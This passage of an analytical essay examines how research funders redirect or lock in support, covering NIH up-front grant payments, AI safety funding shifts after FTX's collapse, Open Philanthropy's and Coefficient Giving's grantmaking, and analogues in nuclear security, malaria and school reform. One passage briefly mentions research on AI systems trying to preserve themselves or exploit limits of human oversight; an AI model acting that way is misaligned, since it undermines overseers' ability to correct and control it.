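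HHMI's investigators changed subject without any such payment, but they could choose their new subjects, so this need not contradict Myers. A funder can get researchers to change subject at little cost by giving them freedom, but has to pay if it wants them to move to a particular subject. If a decisive finding shows that lie detection fails, the team can move to almost any promising agenda, and freedom may be enough. But if a breakthrough makes AI control much more valuable, the funder needs researchers to move to AI control specifically.

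The amount of money needed to redirect scientists also depends on their other options. NIH applicants could ignore a call and apply for an ordinary grant on their usual subject. In a field where one funder supplies most of the money, researchers have fewer options if that funder stops paying for the old agenda, so redirecting them would probably take less money, though some would leave the field instead.

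### Paying for several years at once

A funder can also change when it pays without changing how long a grant lasts. In 2025, the NIH, which usually pays for grants year by year, paid for many more of them in full at the start. According to Berg, the NIH argued that this would leave more money for new research each year.

Switching to up-front payment is difficult because the funder must keep paying for old grants, which leaves less money for new ones. Suppose a funder has $400 million a year and supports 400 researchers on four-year grants of $1 million a year, with 100 new grants starting annually. It then starts paying for each new grant up front, at $4 million. In the first year it still owes $300 million on old grants, and the remaining $100 million pays for only 25 new ones. It can afford 50 in the second year, 75 in the third and the usual 100 from the fourth year on. Over the first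 three years, it makes 150 fewer new grants than it would have without the change. Afterwards the whole budget is available for new grants every year, but the funder still starts only 100, so researchers change projects no more often than before.

The NIH made a partial version of this change. The table shows its record for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, which end in September, from AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Competitive awards are new grants and renewals that had to compete for funding. The 2024 and 2025 numbers for these awards are calculated from percentage changes that AAMC published.

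| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants awarded | about 64,000 | about 58,500 | about 56,600 |
| Competitive awards | about 16,000 | about 13,000 | 15,680 |
| Up-front payments for competitive research projects | $0.96 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Share of competitive research projects paid up front | 10% | 25% | 22% |

The NIH's competitive awards fell by 19% in 2025. *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, from the nurse leaders' association AONL, reports that the number of researchers who won the NIH's standard grant dropped from 7,720 to 5,885. Success rates for established researchers fell from 27% to 20%. NIH leaders acknowledged that paying grants up front had probably reduced the number of early-career winners, though more early-career researchers had also applied. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second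 Trump Administration* also describes the policy as a likely contributor to the fall in awards, which occurred even though the NIH spent more on them than its average for the previous three years.

Up-front payment cannot explain the whole fall. In 2026 the NIH spent nearly as much this way as in 2025, yet competitive awards recovered to within 2% of their 2024 level. The 2025 numbers also reflect months of delays and cancelled grants. The money paid up front in 2025 also reduced what the NIH owed in 2026. Using a model he published early in 2026, Berg estimated that this would allow about 600 extra grants that year, but that continuing to pay up front at the 2025 rate would mean about 970 fewer.

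The total number of grants kept falling in 2026, partly because of how the NIH counts them. It records a new award each year for a grant it pays annually, but only one for a grant it pays in full up front. The decline therefore overstates how much research stopped.

Congress limited up-front payments in 2026 to the previous year's level. According to AAMC, the administration has since proposed paying for all competitive research projects up front in 2027, which would bring the NIH much closer to the example above. The change would be easier for a fast-growing funder. Berg estimated that a budget increase of 4% above inflation would have prevented any loss of new grants at the 2025 rate, and Coefficient's budget is growing far faster than that.

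Up-front payment removes the small risk to the researcher that the funder will stop paying after a year. AAMC notes that grantees must still send yearly progress reports, so the agency learns as much as before but has less opportunity to act on what it learns.

### Who learns of the finding first

Suppose the lie-detector team has a three-year grant and the decisive finding comes in month eight. If the team makes the finding itself and has general support, it can start on something better immediately, and the long grant helps because the team can work for the remaining 28 months without applying for new funding. If another laboratory makes the finding, and the funder accepts it but the team does not, those 28 months are lost. With a one-year grant, the loss would be four months.

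A one-year grant is worse when the team learns before the funder that its research isn't working. Four months before a renewal decision, the team has a strong incentive to call a bad result a temporary setback, and a funder who hears no other account may renew the grant. Azoulay and colleagues describe a similar pressure in their essay on the NIH. They argue that many medical researchers have little chance to change direction because their salaries depend on grants and reviewers want to see preliminary results.

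Their best example is Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah, who asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. Reviewers liked two of them but thought that the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. The NIH approved the grant but strongly recommended that he drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all of his effort into it anyway and had good evidence that it could work within four years. The NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if the results had not come in time.

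Capecchi had a project grant, so even a stated plan may leave more room to change course than the rules suggest. Azoulay and colleagues add that applicants have often finished two of a proposal's three aims before they apply, so money for one project routinely pays for the start of the next. This gives established researchers an unofficial way to change direction. But Capecchi's example comes from a Nobel laureate's career, and a researcher who was equally confident in a hopeless idea could have used the same four years and the same freedom to pursue it.

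Researchers will usually be the first to know that their own method is failing, since they run the experiments. Funders are better placed to notice that a different agenda has become more valuable, because they see the whole field and have no method of their own to defend. Long grants should therefore do more harm when a better agenda appears elsewhere than when the team's own method fails.

Without renewals, three-year grants match one-year grants only if roughly two thirds of teams change course immediately. Nothing in Myers and Tham's results suggests that length alone would have this effect. HHMI's combination of freedom, money and lenient renewal may come closer, but a change in keywords over a career is very different from an immediate response to a finding. The case for long grants in AI safety is stronger for recruiting and keeping people than for making them more willing to change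 direction.

### Professors and the staff of small nonprofits

Tenured professors keep their jobs when a grant ends. In Myers and Tham's sample, which included untenured professors, grants and similar temporary money paid about $25,000 of an average salary of $157,000. At a small AI safety nonprofit, grants may pay for everything, including the director's salary. Its staff are more like the technicians and postdoctoral researchers in a laboratory with a single grant, the group that suffered most in Tham and colleagues' study. Professors who lead university groups, such as Percy Liang at Stanford, are closer to the scientists in these studies, though the students in their groups are not.

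The implications for longer grants are less clear. The survey found that longer grants did not make untenured professors bolder, and nonprofit researchers also lack tenure. But untenured professors face a university deadline that a longer grant doesn't extend, whereas nonprofit researchers' deadline is the end of the grant itself. A three-year grant might give nonprofit researchers some of the security that tenure gives a professor, in which case the survey would underestimate its effect on them.

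AI safety could lose people more easily than biomedicine does. The workers who left laboratories with interrupted funding mostly ended up worse off, but a good machine learning engineer can often earn more at an AI company. A funding gap might therefore do less harm to the engineer than to a biomedical worker, but at least as much harm to the nonprofit as to a laboratory. If the engineer does safety research at the company, the field keeps their skills, but the original funder no longer has any say in how they are used.

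Changing topic, however, is probably easier than Myers's estimate suggests. A biomedical laboratory may need new equipment, animals and years of specialised training to enter another area. The lie-detector team could move to a related problem with mostly the same computers and much of the same code. Its experiments also often take only days or weeks, so a two-year grant may let it try and abandon several ideas in the time a biologist needs to test one.

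## Cases in which AI safety funding changed direction, or was slow to

Some of the fastest changes in AI safety funding happened because a donor lost his money or no longer wanted to pay for certain kinds of work, not because of research results. Changes made in response to research are harder to date, because evidence usually builds up over months or years.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

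The FTX Future Fund opened its first round of applications in early 2022, with a deadline of 21 March. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On 10 November, as FTX collapsed, the fund's whole team resigned. They warned in an open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

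Some FTX-funded grantees never received their money, and others had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors and customers. Open Philanthropy invited both groups to apply for new funding if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community concerned with these problems. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans, and made separate grants to organisations.

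The collapse of FTX affected Open Philanthropy's applicants, although Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX. Within days its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, announced a pause on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy would honour existing commitments and consider urgent requests. It now expected to choose among many more projects, and its resources had shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen.

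The pause lasted about seven weeks. Staff ranked nearly all the grants that these programmes had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-related funders, by asking which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. They then set a new standard based on how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. By this standard, Open Philanthropy would have funded about 40% of its past grantmaking by dollar value, and another 30% under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share it would have funded was 55%. He stressed that the remaining grants had not been bad, and he expected total funding in these areas to stay level or rise.

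This was close to what an informed funder with no past commitments would do, and it shows that a dominant funder can reassess almost everything it supports in less than two months. But the exercise was prompted by a shortage of money, not by the failure of a research agenda. The ranking didn't end any grants by itself. Karnofsky expected to discontinue more grants than usual, while giving organisations time to plan. He was wary of funding projects just above the new standard, because this could create an implicit long-term commitment that Open Philanthropy might later regret. That suggests Open Philanthropy expected a first grant to make renewal harder to refuse.

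The field had two large funders in 2022, which gave it less protection than some people assumed. If two funders each supply half of a field's money and one fails, the other must double its giving to make up the loss. With five equal funders, each of the remaining four would have to give only 25% more. More funders would have helped most if their wealth came from different sources. In comments on a later Open Philanthropy announcement, Dustin Moskovitz recalled that he had seen FTX's arrival as the start of a trend towards more funders, but no longer felt this way after FTX disappeared.

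### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas within its existing programmes. These areas accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. By default, it would also stay out of new causes for the time being. It said that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many kinds of work, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

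Good Ventures made this decision itself, not on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy's staff. It had already told the affected grantees, though neither organisation said in its announcement how much notice they had received. Alexander Berger apologised to them on behalf of Open Philanthropy for the unpleasant surprise and for not anticipating it better.

The announcements did not list all the areas. Berger named research on digital minds, or whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, which his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. A commenter added the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates.

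Lightcone Infrastructure was one of the AI safety organisations most affected. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where many alignment researchers publish, and a conference centre in Berkeley. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's explanation that Good Ventures would not accept further recommendations to fund Lightcone. According to Lightcone, the restriction covered almost any project that helped to build the rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning, even if this was a small part of the project.

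Lightcone Infrastructure said in its 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that it needed about $3 million for the next 12 months and had around $200,000 in the bank. It wrote that its past funders could mostly no longer support it, for reasons that had little to do with its cost-effectiveness. Because it was asking for donations, Lightcone had an interest in presenting the matter this way. Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before the 2024 decision. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an exit grant for work other than LessWrong and new projects.

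Donations kept Lightcone open through 2025, but it then needed at least $1.4 million more to avoid closing in 2026. It had therefore gone from a two-year grant to an appeal that it had to repeat after a year.

Moskovitz explained the decision in the discussion below Open Philanthropy's announcement. He thought research on digital minds could lead people to believe that worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious. He also objected to paying, even indirectly, for events that gave a platform to people he loathed. He rejected the idea that the decision was entirely about public relations, and wrote that his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money. Open Philanthropy's judgement did not reassure him, because he had disagreed with the results of too many grants.

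Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, puts more weight on reputation. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Habryka says Open Philanthropy's staff then had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they could fund only projects that were obviously safe for its reputation. The hosts acknowledge that the episode is one-sided. If Habryka is right, the restriction ruled out some projects that Moskovitz himself would not have rejected.

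On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds. Good Ventures was also open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and to some research on the long-term future, case by case. Open Philanthropy published this update about 15 months after the original decision and did not cite a research finding as the reason.

Good Ventures stopped funding these areas without any evidence that the work had failed, so this case is the opposite of lock-in. It could act quickly because few people had to agree, but the same arrangement prevented Open Philanthropy's staff from continuing to fund work they still considered valuable. If there had been several funders of similar size, the staff might have recommended that work to another donor. Moskovitz also wanted more funders, because they could share the effort of choosing and defending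 controversial grants. One commenter replied that more funders would also make it harder to keep money away from projects that could embarrass the whole field.

### A slow response to better prospects

Technical safety research became more promising as language models improved. Researchers could test predictions that had been mostly theoretical, such as whether AI systems would try to preserve themselves or exploit the limits of human oversight, and try ways to prevent such behaviour. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, judged that this spending had been too slow.

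His two main reasons were that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed these grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities. An external search for a senior replacement failed, and Peter Favaloro took over the programme late that year.

In early 2025, the new team issued the call for proposals in 21 research areas, having changed its approval process so that it could make decisions faster. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months and had more available if the applications were good enough. It described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving for the whole year at $157 million across more than 200 grants,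 up from $46 million in 2024.

Open Philanthropy took more than two years to respond if the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 should have been enough evidence to act on, but less than a year if the decisive evidence was the 2024 experiments in which models began to show some of the predicted behaviour. Giving more than tripled within a year of the team getting a new leader. Berger did not mention existing grants as an obstacle, so most of the delay probably came from changing the organisation's view and finding someone to act on it.

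Past disappointment can keep funders away from an agenda, just as past enthusiasm can keep them funding it. Suppose a funder paid for lie-detection research on small, weak models and learned little. It could reasonably have cut its support. But if more capable models later made the same experiments informative, a funder with no history in the area might invest before the original funder did.

Open Philanthropy recognised early that AI companies needed better protection against the theft of their models, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for grants in that area. Berger thought it had probably been too slow to hire for this work as well.

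Forecasts by a dominant funder's leaders can also affect a whole field. In his 2026 letter, Berger wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had half-expected progress to slow in each of the previous few years, and it had not. He worked mainly on global health for most of this period, so his forecasts can't explain all of the delay in technical safety. But he now leads the organisation that supplies most of the field's money.

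There is some evidence that an independent funder would have acted sooner. Coefficient Giving said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported technical safety work before Coefficient expanded its own programme. But that fund was far too small to make up the difference. Manifund estimates that it gave less than a tenth as much in 2025 as Coefficient gave to technical research.

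Whether several large funders would have done better depends on which of Berger's two reasons mattered more. If disappointment with past grants was the main obstacle, a funder without that experience could have moved earlier. But if the main problem was a shortage of people able to judge technical proposals, the funders would have competed to hire the same few candidates.

### $160 million in six weeks

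Coefficient moved much faster in 2026. Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched Resolution in June, hoping to raise between $100 million and $150 million. Pirate Wires (2026) reported on 10 July that Resolution had announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient that week. Resolution said the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is slightly larger than Coefficient's total funding for technical safety in 2025.

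Resolution was founded partly because of research progress. It pointed out that AI systems had become much better at running experiments since late 2025 and had recently begun to contribute to mathematical research. It wanted to use them to automate alignment work. Its founders expected mathematical theory to help, because proofs and experiments are two different ways to catch an AI system's mistakes. If these advances count as the decisive finding, Coefficient responded in well under a year.

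The amount of money available also played a part. Berger's letter described Good Ventures as eager to give faster, and Coefficient Giving wanted new organisations to be ready for a possible wave of donations from people who had become rich through AI. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. A funder with a fixed budget might have judged Resolution just as promising but taken much longer to find $160 million.

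Resolution will receive $108 million, about two thirds of the total, regardless of how well it hires or how much computing power it needs. The other $52 million depends on both. These conditions protect Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution cannot use. They offer less protection against a failed research agenda, because an organisation can hire excellent people while evidence accumulates against its main ideas.

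The grant is a large commitment to one organisation, but Resolution has several lines of research. These include singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, and debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. Resolution's research directors will have considerable freedom and will report to its leader, Geoffrey Irving. If singular learning theory disappointed, Irving could presumably move money to debate without asking Coefficient for a new grant.

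Moving money within Resolution would help less if a finding undermined an assumption that most of its work shares. Its plan relies on AI systems becoming useful alignment researchers before they become too dangerous to trust, and its founders are not confident that this will happen. They also intend to look for obstacles that would show alignment to be difficult, and to publicise them if they find nothing better. That intention is a good reason to fund them, but acting on it would mean reporting bad news while depending on a single funder, at least until they raise money elsewhere.

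Several funders would probably have taken longer to put together a grant of this size. In the earlier model, four funders who all wait for one another take about twice as long on average as one funder acting alone. Resolution's founders preferred a single large organisation partly because they expected it to raise money more easily than several small ones.

A field with more funders might have supported a wider range of groups instead. Resolution acknowledges that there are too few experienced researchers to lead new organisations and that its own hiring could make the shortage worse. Some of its founders came from the government team that ran the Alignment Project, so a grant from the field's largest funder also drew people away from another source of funding. Resolution plans to give a small part of its money to outside researchers, which might partly offset these effects.

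### Bad news about an agenda

All the cases so far involve a change in a donor's circumstances or good news about research. Cases in which researchers found that an agenda was weaker than they had hoped are closer to the lie-detector example.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, gave up on one of its own research agendas. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, and in 2020 about $7.7 million over two years, both as general support. In December 2020, less than a year into the later grant, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its leaders were unsure whether the ideas were wrong or they had carried them out badly. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research.

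General support let MIRI abandon the programme without asking its funder for permission, and a long grant did not stop it from admitting failure. But more than three years passed between the two announcements, so MIRI's freedom to leave an agenda did not quickly lead to a better one. With a project grant, Open Philanthropy might have got some of its money back sooner, but MIRI could also have had a reason to keep quiet about the failure until the grant ended. MIRI had other donors, and having more would not necessarily have sped up the change, because its own researchers were the first to lose confidence in the work.

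In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability method, had performed worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The researchers were paid by their employer, so they could change direction without waiting for a grant to end or persuading an outside funder.

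Philanthropic funding had started to shift before this result appeared. In its 2025 call for proposals, already open in early March, Open Philanthropy requested alternatives to sparse autoencoders. It noted that interpretability had found few practical uses and had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internal workings. It marked with a star research that would apply interpretability techniques to realistic tasks. In this case, a dominant funder encouraged researchers to look beyond the most popular approach without waiting for a single decisive failure.

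This makes the effect of DeepMind's result hard to isolate. A fall in awards for sparse autoencoders after March 2025 could reflect the result, the earlier call or the general doubts behind both. Such a fall would not necessarily be a good sign, because DeepMind tested only particular uses of the method. An informed funder might still pay for research into other uses, or for a team that could explain why the method had failed.

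How individual funders responded would be easier to see in their renewals. Someone could compare teams that worked mainly on sparse autoencoders with similar interpretability teams that did not, and check which received new grants and for what work. Given the length of projects under the 2025 call, many renewal decisions would fall between late 2025 and 2027.

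## Cases from other fields that relied on one large foundation

AI safety is too young to show what happens to a field years after its main funder leaves, or whether a funder that gave up on an agenda was right. Nuclear security, malaria research and American school reform have also depended heavily on one large foundation, and their records go back further.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

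The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on international security in the 1980s. It paid nonprofits and universities to study arms control, advise officials and hold unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts its nuclear grants at about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of the roughly $47 million from all private donors. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts them at around $20 million a year since 2015. If other donors gave $32 million a year, as Toma's figures imply, MacArthur's share would be 38%.

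In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear security one of its Big Bets, which were large, time-limited programmes with ambitious goals. The goal was an international agreement by 2030 to stop producing the uranium and plutonium used in weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. Donald Trump's election in 2016 made this look much harder, and in 2017 the board approved spending more on protecting existing treaties. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), which MacArthur commissioned from the consultancy ORS Impact, found that the foundation moved money but made no significant change to its methods or expected outcomes.

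The grantees had done fairly well at what they could influence. Gienapp and colleagues credited them with helping to close a plutonium facility in South Carolina and contributing to a decision to fund research on safer submarine fuel. But several treaties had collapsed, and the evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from the grantees' work to the goals for 2025 and 2030.

That was close to a decisive finding against one strategy, but it provided little evidence about nuclear security as a whole. The MacArthur Foundation itself warned that applying the evaluation to the wider field or to grantees' work in general would be a misuse of it. Gienapp and colleagues also listed promising opportunities, such as managing the risks of new reactor designs. A funder with uncommitted money might have moved it to those.

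MacArthur decided instead to leave the nuclear field, and told its grantees by email in February 2021, five months after the date on the evaluation. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote on behalf of the programme's staff that they had seen no path to the Big Bet's goals in the time available. This explains the end of the Big Bet better than it explains why MacArthur stopped all nuclear grantmaking. Still, MacArthur pointed to published evidence, whereas Good Ventures said its 2024 withdrawal did not reflect the value of its grantees' work.

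### What the final grants achieved

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million more over three years. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this. It rates progress on a four-point scale of "no", "some", "mixed" and "good", in ascending order.

| Purpose of the final grants | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep core organisations running | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |
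| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Develop alternatives to nuclear deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Limit the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |

Only the grants to core organisations were mainly exit grants. They were flexible, multi-year grants averaging about $1.3 million. All ten organisations looked for other funding, and nearly half found at least some. Most still worried about whether they could continue as before.

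MacArthur spent the other half of the money largely on starting or expanding work that it would not continue to fund. The researchers studying alternatives to deterrence had only about two years and were still producing their main results when the evaluators finished. A few grantees in the programme for new people reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

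The evaluators interviewed 68 people but stopped in July 2024, too early to see many of the closures or job losses that might follow. Some grantees may also have been reluctant to criticise MacArthur. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets* that his organisation was keeping in touch with MacArthur in the hope that it would reconsider.

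Exit grants gave these organisations time but could not provide a new funder. In 2022, Toma expected Longview Philanthropy to give about $10 million a year, which would have reduced the eventual gap to $5 million. Much of that money never came because FTX collapsed. By 2025, the field's largest remaining private funder described support as declining. *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025) reports that this funder organised a group of donors to launch a new fund with up to $10.2 million.

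The new fund's first call drew nearly 500 applications, and the donors awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). On the same day, Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants of its own (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*). Some grants appear in both announcements, and counting them once gives a total of about $10.7 million. This is less than MacArthur alone used to give in an average year, although these donors may make other nuclear grants.

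The topics have changed as well. Three of the fund's 12 projects concern nuclear weapons or escalation in space, and several others model how a nuclear crisis might develop. One will estimate China's stocks of weapons material, but none aims to end production of that material worldwide, as MacArthur's Big Bet did. The shift probably resulted partly from MacArthur's exit, partly from the new donors' stated interest in space and artificial intelligence, and partly from the poor prospects for a global agreement to end production.

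Nuclear security already had several funders, so the useful comparison is with a field whose money was divided more evenly. If five donors had each given a fifth of the $47 million, losing one would have removed 20% of the money instead of 32%. The field would have absorbed that loss more easily, but still with difficulty.

The grantees' experience is somewhat better evidence. Tierney said his organisation was stable because MacArthur supplied only a modest part of its budget, while Toma identified others that had few major funders besides MacArthur. Having several funders probably did protect organisations, but those that attract several may also be better run. Protecting organisations is also not always good for a field. Toma, who has closed an organisation herself, argued that a sole funder can keep a grantee on "philanthropic life-support" for years out of ego, inertia or loyalty, much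 like the lender with a soft budget constraint. She thought MacArthur's exit was a good time for some groups to merge or close.

### The Gates Foundation and malaria research

The Gates Foundation spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research between 2000 and early 2008, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008). That is roughly $150 million a year. In the 1990s the average was $84 million a year, presumably across all funders.

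In a memo to Margaret Chan, the director general of the World Health Organization (WHO), its head of malaria, Arata Kochi, described the dangers of relying on the Gates Foundation. *Gates Foundation’s Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) made the memo public in the New York Times. Kochi accepted that the foundation's money was crucial, but wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'". He argued that because their funding was linked, they had an interest in protecting one another's work, and that independent review was becoming difficult to get.

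This could happen without the foundation telling anyone what to conclude. Suppose one funder supports 80% of the experts in a field, and three experts are picked at random to review a project that the funder paid for. The chance that at least one of them has no tie to the funder is only 49%. If four funders each supported a different 20% of the experts, the chance that at least one reviewer had no tie to the project's funder would be 99%. The advantage of having several funders would shrink if most experts held grants from more than one of them, as successful scientists often do.

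Kochi soon criticised the foundation more directly for pressing scientists to follow its approach to malaria, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). In 2007 the foundation had called for worldwide eradication, which few experts expected within decades. Kochi thought the money would do more good if spent on things such as mosquito nets.

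The Gates Foundation rejected Kochi's argument about a cartel, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* *Science* (2008), a post on the Women's Bioethics blog, noted that the WHO quickly distanced itself from his views. Kochi also had an interest in the dispute. He complained in his memo that the foundation could take over the WHO's policymaking role, and Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) suggested that this might be a turf war, but added that he could still be right. He was well placed to see whether scientists were willing to disagree with the foundation, but his memo is one official's testimony.

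Some later evidence on research topics comes from a 2010 newspaper investigation, summarised in KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*. After the call for eradication, the Gates Foundation put a lot of emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, even though the vaccinated person could still catch it. Researchers also looked for a pill that would both cure the disease and block its spread. These tools matter more for eradicating malaria than for treating or protecting individual patients.

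If the newspaper was right, the foundation changed the direction of research within about three years, so the field was not entrenched in the ordinary sense. But Kochi worried about what happens when the funder itself is wrong. Scientists who quickly follow a funder's new priorities may still be slow to tell the funder that those priorities are mistaken. To test this, someone could compare how often scientists with and without Gates money published results unfavourable to the foundation's approach, before and after 2007.

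Several funders of equal size would have made independent reviewers easier to find, and at least one of them might have stayed focused on mosquito nets and treatment. A comparison with the 1990s can't establish this, because malaria research then had much less money and no funder as large as the Gates Foundation. Without the foundation, the field might have had more varied funding but far less research to review. The case makes it plausible that dependence on one funder entrenched research priorities, but it doesn't show how common this was.

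### New York's small high schools

From 2002, New York City closed large high schools that graduated fewer than 45% of their students and opened small ones in their place. It ran a competition for proposals and favoured those with demanding academic plans, close relationships between teachers and students, and community partners. The Gates Foundation contributed $150 million. RealClearEducation's *Small High Schools Post Big Gains* (2014) names the Carnegie Corporation as another funder.

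The Gates Foundation stopped funding small schools in 2008. According to MDRC, a research organisation that tests social programmes, the foundation cited disappointing rates of college readiness. The decision was quick for education, because a student who entered one of the first schools in 2002 could not graduate before 2006 or finish a four-year degree before 2010.

By then, the city had also made a much better test possible. Of the 123 small schools that did not select students by academic record, 105 had more applicants than places and admitted students by lottery. Bloom and Unterman explain in *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates* that the winners and losers of a large lottery are alike on average before they start high school, so any later difference between them can be attributed to the chance to attend a small school. This rules out the possibility that the small schools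 did well only because more motivated families applied.

MDRC published its first results in June 2010, two years after Gates stopped. Chalkbeat's *City’s small high schools lift graduation rates, report concludes* (2010) gives a four-year graduation rate of nearly 69% for small-school students and about 62% for the comparison group. A later MDRC study covered everyone who entered in the schools' first three years and found a larger difference, 70.4% against 60.9%.

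*Transforming the High School Experience* (Bloom, Thompson and Unterman, 2010) acknowledges that Gates paid for this research. The foundation had left the small-schools programme, and it then helped to produce the best evidence that leaving might have been a mistake. Economists at Duke and MIT, Atila Abdulkadiroglu, Weiwei Hu and Parag Pathak, then used the same kind of lottery and also found benefits. Education Next's *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent* complained that the foundation had said nothing about the good results.

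The evidence on college, the foundation's stated concern, is less favourable. Chalkbeat's *New York City’s experiment with small high schools* (2019) describes a study of about 10,000 lottery students. More of the lottery winners stayed in college, but there was no clear effect on how many completed a degree. Some may have needed more than four years to finish. The foundation was too pessimistic about the schools in general, but its doubts about college had some basis.

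The lotteries also don't show that small schools would work everywhere. New York replaced some very weak schools, and its new ones differed from them in much more than size. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *NYC Small Schools of Choice Evidence Summary* (2017) puts the programme just below its top rating, in a category mainly for programmes that have succeeded in one place and need a trial elsewhere. Gates's decision to stop may have been wrong for New York but right for some other cities.

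Given what it could have known in 2008, the foundation probably should have paused expansion and waited for the lottery results. A similar choice in AI safety would be to fund the experiment that shows whether a failing lie detector can be repaired. Four funders might have been less likely than one to all leave too soon, unless they all relied on the same college readiness figures.

The New York schools survived mainly because the city paid for them. Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *New York City's Small Schools of Choice* notes that outside partners contributed relatively little to their running costs. The city's money kept the schools open for students already enrolled, whereas in a field run by nonprofits another funder would have had to step in. The foundation that withdrew might otherwise have helped to open more schools, but nobody has measured how many there would have been or how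 good. The lotteries therefore provide only weak evidence about how much its exit mattered, though they are strong evidence that the existing schools worked.

### How AI safety differs

A funder of AI safety can often discover a mistake sooner than a funder of arms control or schools. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that people had worked on reducing weapons material since the 1960s and that five to ten years was too short to expect a breakthrough. In New York, it took four years to learn whether a single class would graduate. If a funder drops lie detection too early, another laboratory might show within months that the method works. But dropping it for even a year could also do more harm than a similar gap in those fields, because language models change quickly. This faster pace weakens the case for copying MacArthur's three-year wind-down in full,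 although the researchers would still need time to find work.

Coefficient Giving expects to spend more than 60 times as much in 2026 as MacArthur typically gave to nuclear security in a year. The other nuclear donors would have had to give about 47% more to replace MacArthur, while the other AI safety funders on Manifund's list would have to more than double their giving to replace Coefficient, even after their rapid growth this year. A complete exit by Coefficient would therefore be much worse for AI safety than MacArthur's was for nuclear security. If Coefficient dropped only one agenda or grantee, it might do less damage, because the other funders' giving is growing, whereas MacArthur's grantees had to look for money in a shrinking field.

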